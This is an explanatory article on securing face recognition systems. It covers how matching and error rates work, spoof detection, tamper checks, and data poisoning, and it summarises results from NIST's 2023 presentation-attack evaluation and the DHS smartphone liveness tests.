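# Protecting face recognition: spoofing tests, watermarks and defences against poisoned training data

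## How a face recognition system works and where it can be attacked

A face recognition system uses an image of a person's face to establish who they are. Phones use face recognition to unlock the screen, banks use it to open accounts for customers they never meet, and border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photos. Often no staff are beside the camera, so software alone has to determine whose face it is and whether a live face is present.

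An attacker can target a face recognition system through what its camera sees, through its model file and the images it handles, or through its training data. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which many vendors call liveness detection, looks for photos, screens and masks in front of the camera. Watermarks are marks hidden in a model or an image. A fragile watermark breaks when somebody alters the file, which reveals the change, while a robust watermark survives alteration and shows where the file came from. To defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or altered examples in the training data, developers can restrict who may change the data, or search the data and the finished model for signs of tampering.

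### One login, from camera to decision

Suppose a customer logs in to a bank on a phone. The camera takes a still or a short video, and presentation attack detection (PAD) software checks it for a presentation attack, meaning a fake or altered face shown to the camera. Passive PAD uses the picture alone. Active PAD requires the customer to blink or turn their head, and hardware-based PAD uses extra signals such as near-infrared light or flashes from the screen. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) make these distinctions in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluation that covered only passive software. Some systems run the spoof check after the face comparison or alongside it, but a login has to pass both.

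Next, software finds the face in the picture and aligns it, so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fall in roughly the same place. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a widely used method for training face recognition models, aligned each face by five points and cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns the cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. ArcFace's embeddings had 512 numbers, and the network took between 9 and 15 milliseconds per face, depending on the size of the network.

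The bank or the phone already holds a reference embedding from the day the customer enrolled. To compare the old list *a* with the new list *b*, most systems of this kind use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means more similar faces. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three numbers per face. If the customer's reference is (2, 1, 2) and the new photo is (2, 2, 1), each arrow has length √9 = 3. The top of the fraction is 2·2 + 1·2 + 2·1 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. A stranger whose photo gives (−1, 2, 2) scores 4/9, or about 0.44, at an angle of 64 degrees. Doubling every number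 in a list would not change the similarity, because it depends only on the directions of the arrows.

In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the bank accepts scores of 0.6 and above (an invented figure), it admits the customer and rejects the stranger. In practice, light, pose and age all shift the embedding, so scores for the same person overlap with scores for different people, and any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. At 0.9 the bank would reject both the customer and the stranger, and at 0.4 it would admit both.

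NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to the online services of US federal agencies, require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for logins in every demographic group, and recommend an FNMR below 5 per cent. Operators usually favour a low FMR, as NIST notes, because a wrongly rejected customer can try again. The volume on identity proofing, the check that new applicants are who they claim to be, sets a stricter FNMR limit of 1 in 100. Vendors also compare themselves by FNMR. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported their placings by that rate in NIST's ongoing test of face verification.

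An FMR of 1 in 10,000 applies only to impostors who make no effort to imitate the customer. In the test behind the figure, one person shows their own face and claims to be somebody else. NIST states that the rate does not account for active impersonation and that a face is not secret, since anyone can photograph it or find a picture online. If an attacker holds up a good photo of the customer, the new embedding may well be close to the reference, because the photo does show the customer. The recognition model is then working as intended, and only the spoof check can stop the attack. Partly for this reason, the guidelines allow biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a device that holds a secret key.

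### The training set and the gallery

A face recognition model learns from pictures of people it will probably never have to recognise. Developers collect a training set containing many labelled pictures of each of thousands of people, then train the network as a classifier to name the person in each picture. Deng and colleagues trained on several such sets. One, a cleaned-up version of a public dataset, held 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people.

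During training the network has a last layer that contains one arrow for each person in the training set. For every picture, the method measures the angle between the picture's embedding and each of these arrows, and penalises the network by

$$\text{penalty} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_k - \cos(\theta_y + m)]\big)\Big)$$

Here θ with the index *y* is the angle to the right person's arrow, the angles with the index *k* belong to everyone else, and *s* is a scale factor, which Deng and colleagues set to 64. The method averages the penalty over a batch of pictures. It takes its name from the margin *m*, which they set to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The formula adds this margin to the angle to the right person's arrow, which makes the task artificially harder. A picture 60 degrees from its own person's arrow has a cosine of 0.50, but with the margin the formula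 uses the cosine of about 89 degrees, which is 0.02. To reduce the penalty, the network has to move pictures of one person much closer together than plain classification would require. During training, the typical angle between a picture and its own person's arrow fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

After training, the developers remove the last layer. The remaining network can turn any face into an embedding, even the face of someone who was not in the training data. Deng and colleagues removed from the training data anyone who also appeared in the test data, so that their results would measure this ability rather than memorisation.

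A deployed system keeps the people it is meant to recognise in an enrolment gallery, which is separate from the training data. The gallery holds one or more reference embeddings for each person, and adding a new customer requires no retraining. An attacker who swaps a reference in one bank's gallery can take over one account at that bank, whereas poisoning a training set may affect every organisation that later installs the resulting model, even though none of their customers appear in the poisoned data. Results on poisoned image classifiers also need retesting before anyone applies them to faces, because an ordinary classifier keeps the layer of labels that a face recognition model discards.

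### Verification, identification and the attacker's aim

The bank login is an example of verification, or one-to-one comparison. The customer claims an identity, and the system checks the face against that customer's reference. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the system works without a claimed identity. It compares the face with the whole gallery and returns the closest candidates, if any score high enough. Police searches and watchlists work like this, as do checks for people who try to enrol twice. The same embeddings are used for both verification and identification. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which applies the ArcFace method to heartbeat recordings, uses cosine similarity between two embeddings for verification and a ranking over the gallery for identification.

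A search of a larger gallery is more likely to produce a false match. If every comparison carried an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of a false match, the probability of at least one in a search among 1,000 people would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Among 10,000 people, it would be 63 per cent. Real comparisons are not independent, because relatives resemble each other, but the risk still rises with the size of the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore reports the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that wrongly return somebody, as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

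For identity proofing, NIST caps this rate at 1 in 1,000 searches, and the test gallery must be at least 90 per cent as large as the real one. On the simple assumption above, a system with a gallery of 10,000 would meet the cap only if the risk per comparison were no more than about 1 in 10 million. NIST also forbids providers to refuse an applicant because of such a search until a person has reviewed the result.

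Attackers aim at either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, the attacker wants to be recognised as someone else, for instance to get into a bank account. In evasion, the attacker wants to go unrecognised, for instance to avoid a match on a watchlist or to enrol a second time under a new name. An impersonator needs a high similarity score with one particular reference, while an evader needs low scores with all of them, which leaves far more freedom in the choice of disguise. *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems* (Ramachandra and Busch, 2017) describes a young traveller from Hong Kong who boarded a flight to Canada in a silicone mask that made him look like an old man, but he did not need to resemble any particular old man. The two aims overlap, because a person who passes for someone else also hides their own identity, so Ngan and colleagues reused their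 impersonation attacks in the test for evasion.

### The error rates of the spoof check

The spoof check has its own threshold, separate from the similarity threshold, and its own two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as attacks. A high APCER leads to fraud, while a high BPCER annoys customers and creates extra work for staff.

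In the NIST test, each detector gave every picture a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). The ten presentations below have invented scores on the same scale. The detector rejects any presentation that scores at or above the threshold.

| Presentation | Score | Threshold −0.5 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user A | −0.9 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
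| Genuine user B | −0.7 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Genuine user C | −0.6 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Silicone mask 1 | −0.4 | rejects | accepts (error) | accepts (error) |
| Genuine user D | −0.2 | rejects (error) | accepts | accepts |
| Printed photo 1 | 0.1 | rejects | rejects | accepts (error) |
| Genuine user E | 0.3 | rejects (error) | rejects (error) | accepts |
| Silicone mask 2 | 0.5 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
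| Photo on a tablet | 0.8 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Printed photo 2 | 0.9 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

With the threshold at 0, the detector misses one attack in five and rejects one genuine user in five, so APCER and BPCER are both 20 per cent. At 0.4 it accepts every genuine user, but APCER rises to 40 per cent. At −0.5 it catches every attack, but BPCER rises to 40 per cent. Only the threshold differs between the three columns. A vendor's claim of zero APCER therefore means little without the BPCER at the same threshold.

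Ngan and colleagues deal with this by fixing one rate and reporting the other. For an automatic border gate, where nearly every traveller is genuine and long queues are a serious problem, they suggest holding BPCER at 1 per cent and reporting APCER. For access to a bank account, they suggest fixing APCER and reporting BPCER. They also report each type of attack separately. A pooled rate can hide differences between types: in the small table, at a threshold of 0, the pooled APCER is 20 per cent, but the detector catches all three photos and only one of the two masks. Across the 82 detectors they tested, accuracy varied widely with the type of attack.

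APCER measures only the spoof check. An attacker who passes it must still match the customer's reference, so if APCER is 20 per cent and half of the attacks that pass also match, 10 per cent of attempts succeed. Testers measure the combined result with the impostor attack presentation accept rate, for which NIST sets a limit of below 7 per cent. Genuine customers can also be rejected at either step. With a BPCER of 1 per cent and an FNMR of 5 per cent, a genuine customer fails about 6 per cent of the time, if the two errors are independent.

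### Where each attack enters

Ramachandra and Busch describe nine weak points along the path from camera to decision, following the international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-1. An attacker can show the camera a fake face or replace the picture after the camera has captured it. They can also tamper with the software that extracts the embedding, swap the embedding, or manipulate the comparison. They can replace the stored reference in the database or on its way to the comparison, and they can change the score or override the decision. Only the fake face involves the camera. Researchers have studied this attack the most, partly because a fake face is easy to make and using one requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

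That map shows a system in operation, and none of its nine points concerns the training data. Poisoning happens before the system is running, sometimes at a different organisation, and takes effect during operation even if nobody has changed the model since. The table lists poisoning alongside the attacks on the running system.

| Attack | Where it enters | Defence meant for it | What the defence does not cover |
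|---|---|---|---|
| Fake face: photo, screen or mask | In front of the camera | PAD | Video that never passes through the lens |
| Injected video | Between the camera and the software | Checks on the camera and its connection, injection detection | A mask in front of a genuine camera |
| Adversarial pattern | In front of the camera, aimed at the recognition model | Training against such patterns, detectors for them | An ordinary photo of the victim |
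| Altered model | The stored model file | Hash, digital signature, fragile watermark | A fault already in the model when its owner signed or marked it |
| Altered image | A stored or transmitted face image | Hash, digital signature, fragile watermark | An unaltered picture of a fake face |
| Poisoned data | The training set | Control over changes, provenance records, searches for backdoors | Changes to the model after training |

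A defence that works against one of these attacks can't be assumed to work against the others, because each defence examines something different. Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for traces of paper, glass or silicone. An injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a false image or video into the system behind the camera, may use a real recording of the customer's live face, which has no such traces. Checking that the picture came from a genuine camera does not reveal a mask worn in front of that camera. Ngan and colleagues left injection out of their test, and the European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* excludes presentation attack testing, so a product that passes one kind of test still has to take the other.

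Adversarial patterns are harder to classify. An adversarial pattern is a printed, worn or displayed design computed to make a recognition model misjudge a face. If the attacker wears it in front of the camera, it fits the ISO definition of a presentation attack. However, the wearer's face is live and mostly uncovered, so a detector trained on photos and full masks may miss the attack. Finding out requires testing the detector on such patterns, because a low APCER on printed photos does not show whether it will detect them.

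Good recognition results are weak evidence that a model is free of the effects of poisoned data. Poisoning usually aims to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An ordinary accuracy test contains no triggers, so a model with a backdoor can still have a very low false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR).

### Access, hashes and signatures

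How much an attack experiment proves depends on what the attacker could see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals and can calculate exactly how each change to a picture will move the embedding. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, or nothing at all. Attackers who get a similarity score can tell whether their last attempt came closer, while those who get only a yes or no learn much less. Attackers who see nothing can prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. A high success rate under white-box conditions therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how easily an outsider could exploit it.

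Operators can slow black-box attacks by limiting failed login attempts. NIST allows at most five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system has adequate PAD. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with PAD, it must disable biometric login. An attack that needs thousands of answers from the live system would run into these limits, but they don't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model.

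Defenders' options also depend on their access to the model. The owner can inspect the model file, but a customer who uses the model over the internet can only send pictures and look at the answers.

Anyone who has the model file can use a cryptographic hash, the standard tool for detecting alteration. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same string or recover the file from the string. To check a model, the owner computes its hash again and compares it with the recorded value. This works only if the attacker cannot change the record as well.

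A digital signature removes that weakness. The owner computes the hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this file and this key, and an attacker who alters the file cannot produce a new signature without the private key. NIST also relies on signatures against injected video. A device can send an attestation, a signed statement about its make, condition and sensors, which the bank can use to judge whether the picture comes from a camera it trusts.

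Both tools can show that a file has not changed, but not that it was sound to begin with. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature is valid even though the model has a backdoor. Hashes also change completely when a photo is saved again with slightly different compression, even though the face in it looks the same. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no file to hash, which is one reason researchers have looked for test inputs that make the model give different outputs if somebody has altered it.

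## The NIST test of 82 spoof-detection algorithms

In early 2023 NIST tested 82 presentation attack detection (PAD) algorithms from 45 developers. Ngan and colleagues published the results that September, and NIST does not appear to have published a second round since. The results are therefore a 2023 baseline for passive software, which analyses only the picture. Developers have had more than three years to improve on them.

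### How the test worked

Developers could each submit up to two algorithms, free of charge, from 3 January to 28 February 2023. They sent compiled software, which NIST ran on its own computers against stored images that it does not share with developers. NIST tested every algorithm on the same images, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,218 of genuine people, and on a much smaller set of videos. A fixed colour camera took all of them. Each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, roughly in the centre, which would make it easier to judge than a selfie taken in poor light.

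The attacks fell into nine types, all publicly documented. NIST had planned to name none of them, so that developers could not tune their software to the test. After seeing the results, it named the three that several developers' software detected well: a photo on paper or on a tablet, a flexible silicone mask over the whole head, and an ordinary protective face mask. The other six, which got through more often, are identified only by number.

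For each attack type, Ngan and colleagues report the APCER at 1 per cent BPCER, which they call convenience-focused, and the BPCER at 1 per cent APCER, which they call security-focused. At the convenience setting, a detector rejects about 212 of the genuine images. The convenience threshold is the same for every attack type because it depends only on the genuine images, while the security threshold varies by attack type.

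### The best result for each impersonation attack

NIST tested how well all 82 algorithms detected impersonation, using five of the nine attack types, and repeated the photo attack with the picture zoomed in. The table gives the best result for each test and the algorithm that achieved it, identified by NIST's label, which combines the developer's name with a number.

| Attack | Images | Lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Lowest BPCER at 1% APCER |
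|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, undisclosed | 1,119 | 7% (kakao-001) | 6.9% (iproov-000) |
| Type 3, silicone mask | 207 | 0% (stcon-001) | 0.03% (stcon-001) |
| Type 4, undisclosed | 619 | 13% (cyberlink-002) | 20% (aware-001) |
| Type 7, undisclosed | 4,573 | 1.2% (cyberlink-002) | 1.2% (cyberlink-002) |
| Type 8, photo on paper or tablet | 1,417 | 0% (four algorithms) | 0.01% (idrnd-001) |
| Type 8, zoomed | 1,417 | 0.5% (idrnd-001) | 0.6% (idrnd-001) |

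At the convenience setting, the best algorithm missed 7 per cent of type 1 attacks, or about 78 pictures. A bank that insisted on catching 99 per cent of these attacks would do best with iproov-000, but would turn away nearly 7 per cent of its genuine customers. At the convenience setting, however, iproov-000 missed every type 1 attack. It had failed to process 1.6 per cent of the genuine images, and NIST counts each failure as a rejection, so no usable threshold could bring its BPCER down to the 1 per cent that the setting requires.

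stcon-001 missed none of the 207 pictures of silicone masks, but with so few pictures, a true miss rate of up to about 1.5 per cent could produce the same result. NIST reports the miss rate as 0 ± 0 because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same scores, and no resample can include an error if the original scores contain none.

Type 4 attacks were the hardest to detect. The best algorithm missed 13 per cent of them and the tenth best missed 59 per cent. Catching 99 per cent would have meant rejecting at least one genuine user in five. On Type 7, the best algorithm, from CyberLink, missed 1.2 per cent of attacks, and the best from any other developer missed 6 per cent.

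Photos on paper or a tablet are the simplest attack in the test. Four algorithms, from Alice Biometrics, Idemia and ID R&D, missed none of the 1,417 photos. At the same setting, the middle-ranked algorithm missed about 40 per cent of them. The middle-ranked algorithm for silicone masks missed about 82 per cent, and the one for type 1 attacks missed about 90 per cent.

These differences explain why two accounts of the same results disagreed. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best software was good enough to give businesses confidence that they were catching most spoofs, at least in the laboratory. In NIST's announcement, Mei Ngan said that some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types of attack "but none caught them all". Biometric Update's conclusion holds for the best algorithms on the easier attacks.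 A buyer who knows only that a product contains passive PAD should expect performance closer to the middle of the field.

### Photos with their edges out of view

In most of the ordinary photo attacks, the picture includes the attacker's hands and the edge of the paper or tablet. In the zoomed version, only the displayed photo is in view. Fourteen algorithms missed 1 per cent or less of the ordinary photo attacks, but only idrnd-001 stayed below 1 per cent on the zoomed ones. The miss rate of alice-001 rose from 0 to 22 per cent, and that of cyberlink-002 from 1.6 to 60 per cent.

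The threshold was the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the pictures of the attacks. The way such software learns probably explains it. If most of the attack pictures in its training data show fingers or a tablet's frame, a network can separate them from genuine selfies by looking for straight edges around the face, without learning much about the face itself. When the edges are out of view, it can use only fainter traces, such as the grain of a print or reflections on glass.

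This remains an inference, because NIST ran the algorithms without examining how they worked. Zooming also makes the face larger, which may upset a detector that expects a certain scale. Ngan and colleagues' full tables show that some weaker algorithms improved with zooming, although they write that errors rose across all algorithms. For example, facedirect-002 went from missing 47 per cent to 30 per cent. Perhaps these algorithms relied on the skin and benefited from a closer view. For judging security, the zoomed figure is the safer guide, since an attacker has no reason to leave the edges in view.

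### One detector against every attack

The best-performer table combines results from several competing products, and no bank can install the winner of each row. But the convenience threshold is the same for every attack type, so the full results also show how a single algorithm performs against all of them. The next table gives these results for four of the strongest algorithms. The last column shows the results when Ngan and colleagues added the four scores together. All figures are APCER at 1 per cent BPCER.

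| Attack | cyberlink-002 | idrnd-001 | kakao-001 | stcon-001 | Sum of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Silicone mask | 1% | 2% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 42% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |
| Photo | 1.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Photo, zoomed | 60% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |

Each of the four missed at least 42 per cent of some kind of attack, and an attacker needs only one kind that works.

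Adding scores, a simple form of fusion, helps because the four detectors fail on different attacks. Suppose two detectors are nearly undecided about a mask, scoring it −0.2 and 0.1, while the other two give it 0.8 and 0.9. The sum is 1.6. If one detector wrongly gives a genuine user 0.6 while the other three each give −0.9, the sum is −2.1. Any threshold between the two sums would classify both correctly. On type 1 attacks, fusion cut the miss rate from 7 per cent for the best single algorithm to 0.4 per cent. On type 4, the rate fell only from 13 to 10 per cent, presumably because the four detectors tended to miss the same pictures.

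Fusion also reduces the number of genuine users rejected under strict security. An operator who wanted to catch 99 per cent of every attack in the table would have to use the strictest threshold that any of them required. Doing so would reject about 40 per cent of genuine users with idrnd-001 alone and about 16 per cent with the sum, which is still far too many for most services.

The fused results would probably be somewhat worse on new images, because Ngan and colleagues chose the four algorithms for doing well in this test and then measured the sum on the same images. The four are also slow. Each took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per image on one of NIST's server-class machines, so running them one after another would take about 11 seconds.

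### Video instead of a still

A video gives the software information that a still doesn't, such as how light moves across a mask. Ngan and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing 747 videos with stills from the same recording sessions. Only 79 of the videos showed impersonation attacks: 54 replayed photos, 15 attacks of type 1 and 10 silicone masks.

At 1 per cent BPCER, the miss rate of alice-001 fell from 12 per cent on stills to 6 per cent on video, and that of stcon-000 fell from 9 to 3 per cent. The two CyberLink algorithms did as well on stills as on video, while the miss rate of kakao-001 rose from 1 to 4 per cent. With 79 attacks, each extra miss adds 1.3 percentage points, so many of these differences amount to only two or three videos. The published top ten also ranks algorithms by their video results, which favours those that happened to do better on video. Video probably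 helps some detectors, but the data are too limited to say by how much. The videos also typically lasted 25 seconds, which is a long time for a customer to look into a camera.

### Weaker results for evasion

Only 27 of the algorithms attempted to detect evasion. NIST tested them on all nine attack types, including the five from the impersonation test.

The best evasion detector missed 62 per cent of type 4 attacks, while the best impersonation detector missed 13 per cent. The lowest miss rates for silicone masks were 5 per cent for evasion and 0 for impersonation, and for zoomed photos they were 6 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Part of the gap arises because ID R&D and STCON, two of the strongest developers on impersonation, did not enter the evasion test. But the gap also appears within single products. Cyberlink-002 missed 1.6 per cent of ordinary photo attacks when used to detect impersonation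 and 51 per cent when used to detect evasion. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack. A good impersonation score is therefore a poor guide to how a product would perform on a watchlist.

Protective face masks were easy for a few developers to detect. Both algorithms from Rank One Computing caught all 1,209 pictures of people in surgical or fabric masks, while the tenth-best algorithm missed half.

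The choice of threshold mattered a great deal for evasion. On type 7, cyberlink-002 missed 52 per cent of attacks when it rejected 1 per cent of genuine users. Rejecting 3.5 per cent would have cut the misses to 1 per cent. An operator who looked only at the result for 1 per cent rejection would have dismissed a detector that worked well at a slightly higher rate.

Fusion helped here too, though less reliably. Compared with the best single algorithm, the sum of four algorithms cut the miss rate from 62 to 26 per cent on type 4 and from 14 to 1.7 per cent on type 7. But it missed 15 per cent of zoomed photos, against 6 per cent for the best single algorithm, and 4 per cent of type 5 attacks, where kakao-001 alone missed none. When only one of the four algorithms detects an attack, a weak one can make the combined result worse.

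### Genuine users of different race and sex

Ngan and colleagues also checked whether detectors wrongly reject some groups more often than others. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it rejected as close to 3 per cent of white men as possible, then measured its BPCER for white women and for Black and Asian men and women. The rates varied between algorithms, and no group had clearly higher rates overall.

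That result gives a buyer little assurance about any particular product, because one algorithm may treat a group badly even if another does not. The groups also varied in size, from 9,265 pictures of white women to 665 of Asian men. If the true rate for Asian men were 3 per cent, chance alone could put the measured rate between about 1.7 and 4.3 per cent. The check used only genuine images, so it does not show whether attacks pass more easily when the attacker or the victim belongs to a particular group.

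### What the test left out and what has followed

NIST excluded injected video and hardware-based PAD, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported before the test began. A phone with an infrared sensor may therefore catch masks that these algorithms missed. NIST also left out active checks. The algorithms judged each stored picture once, whereas a real attacker can adjust the angle and try again. The algorithms were also prototypes, and a vendor's product may contain a different version.

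By late 2024, NIST had paused its spoof-detection (PAD) testing until it could acquire more data, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. NIST's April 2025 slides, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), still listed PAD among its face benchmarks. NIST's programme page lists the tests to which developers may submit a new version every four months, and PAD is not among them.

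Other organisers have continued offline testing. LivDet-Face, a competition run by Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, held its third edition in 2026, using ten attack types and data that no entrant had seen. Incode, a vendor that took part, reports that its software won the video category with an average classification error rate of 4.74 per cent. That rate is the mean of APCER and BPCER, so it cannot be compared with NIST's figures, which were measured with one of the two fixed at 1 per cent. In a separate test for the US Department of Homeland Security, only one of 12 passive systems met the required APCER, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

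## The DHS tests with volunteers and smartphones

NIST's 2023 evaluation ran software on stored images, so it could not show how many customers would pass a spoof check on their own phones. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) studies this at the Maryland Test Facility, where paid volunteers use ordinary smartphones and testers attack the same kinds of system with fake faces. DHS has completed two rounds, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) in 2024 and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025. Both covered three steps of opening an account remotely: checking an identity document, matching a selfie to it, and the spoof check (PAD). In each round at least one system stopped every attack, but most of those that did also rejected more genuine users than DHS allowed on at least one phone.

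### Live users and recorded samples

According to an archived DHS page, *The Maryland Test Facility (MdTF)*, the facility has three bays that each hold up to 50 volunteers, and DHS used it to test airport entry and exit procedures under simulated conditions. The contractor SAIC plans and runs the identity tests.

Testers can't use old recordings to test an active system, because the user has to respond to its prompts. Instead, each volunteer goes through the whole procedure on a phone, and the testers record whether the system accepts the volunteer, how long it takes and whether the volunteer was satisfied. To measure security, the testers present fake faces to the same system.

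For passive systems, the facility collects pictures and videos first and runs the vendors' software on them afterwards. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it leaves out the screens and instructions that a customer would see. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that in 2024 staff supervised the capture of the pictures in good light. The BPCER of an active system includes failures by volunteers who misread a prompt or held the phone badly, while the passive systems received pictures taken with help, so a lower BPCER for passive systems in these tests does not show that they would reject fewer people at home.

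The testers follow a rule they call "failure is suspicious", which treats a system's failure to answer as a rejection. They count this as a false rejection if the user is genuine, but not as an error if the presentation is an attack. A cautious bank would do the same, but under this rule software that crashed every time would have an APCER of 0 and a BPCER of 100 per cent.

DHS groups the attacks into classes A, B and C, from least to most sophisticated. Class A covers the simplest attacks, such as printed photos and photos on a screen. The 2024 test also used paper masks and videos played on a screen, as Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test* reported. These take more preparation and appear to belong to class B. Class C attacks require specialised hardware and considerable effort. The classes describe how hard an attack is to make,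 and a particular detector may still miss a simple attack more often than an elaborate one.

### The 2024 demonstration

DHS selected 21 systems from 25 applications for the demonstration. Six were active and 15 were passive. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. DHS asked for systems that rejected about 1 per cent of genuine users, and set a benchmark of below 3 per cent for both BPCER and APCER. It published the results under aliases such as PAD-A1 for an active system and PAD-P1 for a passive one.

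Two active systems, PAD-A1 and PAD-A3, and two passive systems, PAD-P1 and PAD-P9, stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* identifies PAD-A1 as Idemia's product. As with the silicone masks in the NIST test, the true miss rate may be above zero. It could be up to about 0.25 per cent if a system faced all of the roughly 1,200 attacks, and higher if it faced only some of them.

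One system missed 88 per cent of the screen and print attacks, which are the easiest to make. The median miss rate was 2 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. So most of the systems dealt well with simple attacks, but a buyer who relied on the median could still have bought one that missed most of them.

The active systems failed to accept genuine users more often. Their BPCER ranged from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent, and none met the 3 per cent benchmark. The median active system accepted 85 per cent of genuine users. The check took between 22 and almost 40 seconds, and between 70 and 92 per cent of the volunteers were satisfied, depending on the system. The active systems did better on security. Of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type, ten met the APCER benchmark for class A attacks and six met it for the harder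 classes.

Nine of the 15 passive systems met the BPCER benchmark, and the median passive system made no errors on genuine users. The 11 systems that analysed a single image answered within the five-second limit, while the other four needed a ten-second video. The passive systems did worse on security, meeting the APCER benchmark in only 21 of 45 tested combinations, and fewer systems met it as the attacks became more sophisticated.

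### How much the phone and the lighting matter

In the 2024 demonstration, error rates for both genuine users and attacks varied significantly between phones. PAD-P9, which Biometric Update identified as ID R&D's product, stopped every attack and met the BPCER benchmark on both Android phones, but missed that benchmark on the iPhone 14. A phone's camera and built-in image processing change the picture before any spoof check receives it, so a threshold that suits one phone may be too strict on another.

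Howard and colleagues examined this more closely in an experiment with 634 volunteers in September 2024. They tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures from an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The vendors had configured their systems to reject 1 per cent of genuine users. For the first set of pictures, staff guided each volunteer in office lighting of at least 600 lux. The second set used the same procedure in near darkness, at no more than 20 lux. For the third, volunteers followed instructions on the phone without help, and an app took the picture automatically.

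The next table shows the results of four systems on whichever phone gave the highest BPCER, and how many of the nine systems stayed below 3 per cent on every phone.

| System | Office light, with staff | Automatic capture | Low light, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Systems below 3% on every phone | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

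System C rejected almost no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 per cent of them on the iPhone, 38 per cent on the Pixel and 4 per cent on the Galaxy. A test with one phone in office light would have missed this problem. Only system G's rejection rate stayed below 3 per cent throughout.

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from differences between vendors and phones. Low light multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about four, and automatic capture by about two. For a typical system with a BPCER of 1.4 per cent in office light, the model gives 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in low light. These are averages, and a single product can differ greatly from them, as systems C and G did.

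The higher error rate with automatic capture may have causes other than leaving users alone with the app. The lighting in that part of the experiment was warmer and came more from the front, and the app cropped faces differently on the iPhone and the Android phones. Any of these differences could have made a detector less accurate. They would also occur in real use, so the error rate is still relevant to a bank.

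The experiment included no attacks, so it gives no APCER, but it does point to an indirect security risk. If many customers fail the check in the evening, the operator may loosen the threshold to let them in. Attacks will then pass more easily in good light too, unless the system adjusts its threshold to the conditions.

### Older users and active checks

In 2024, the active systems wrongly rejected 9 per cent of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. The older group had a significantly higher BPCER in ten of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type. Differences by gender, race and skin tone were not consistent.

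Only one or two of the 15 passive systems showed a significant difference for any given demographic group. This suggests that older volunteers had trouble with the prompts or with handling the phone, rather than that the software misjudged older faces. But the passive test can't confirm this, because staff helped take the pictures and could correct problems that an older customer might have at home. A bank with many older customers would need to test the complete procedure with them, whichever type of system it chose.

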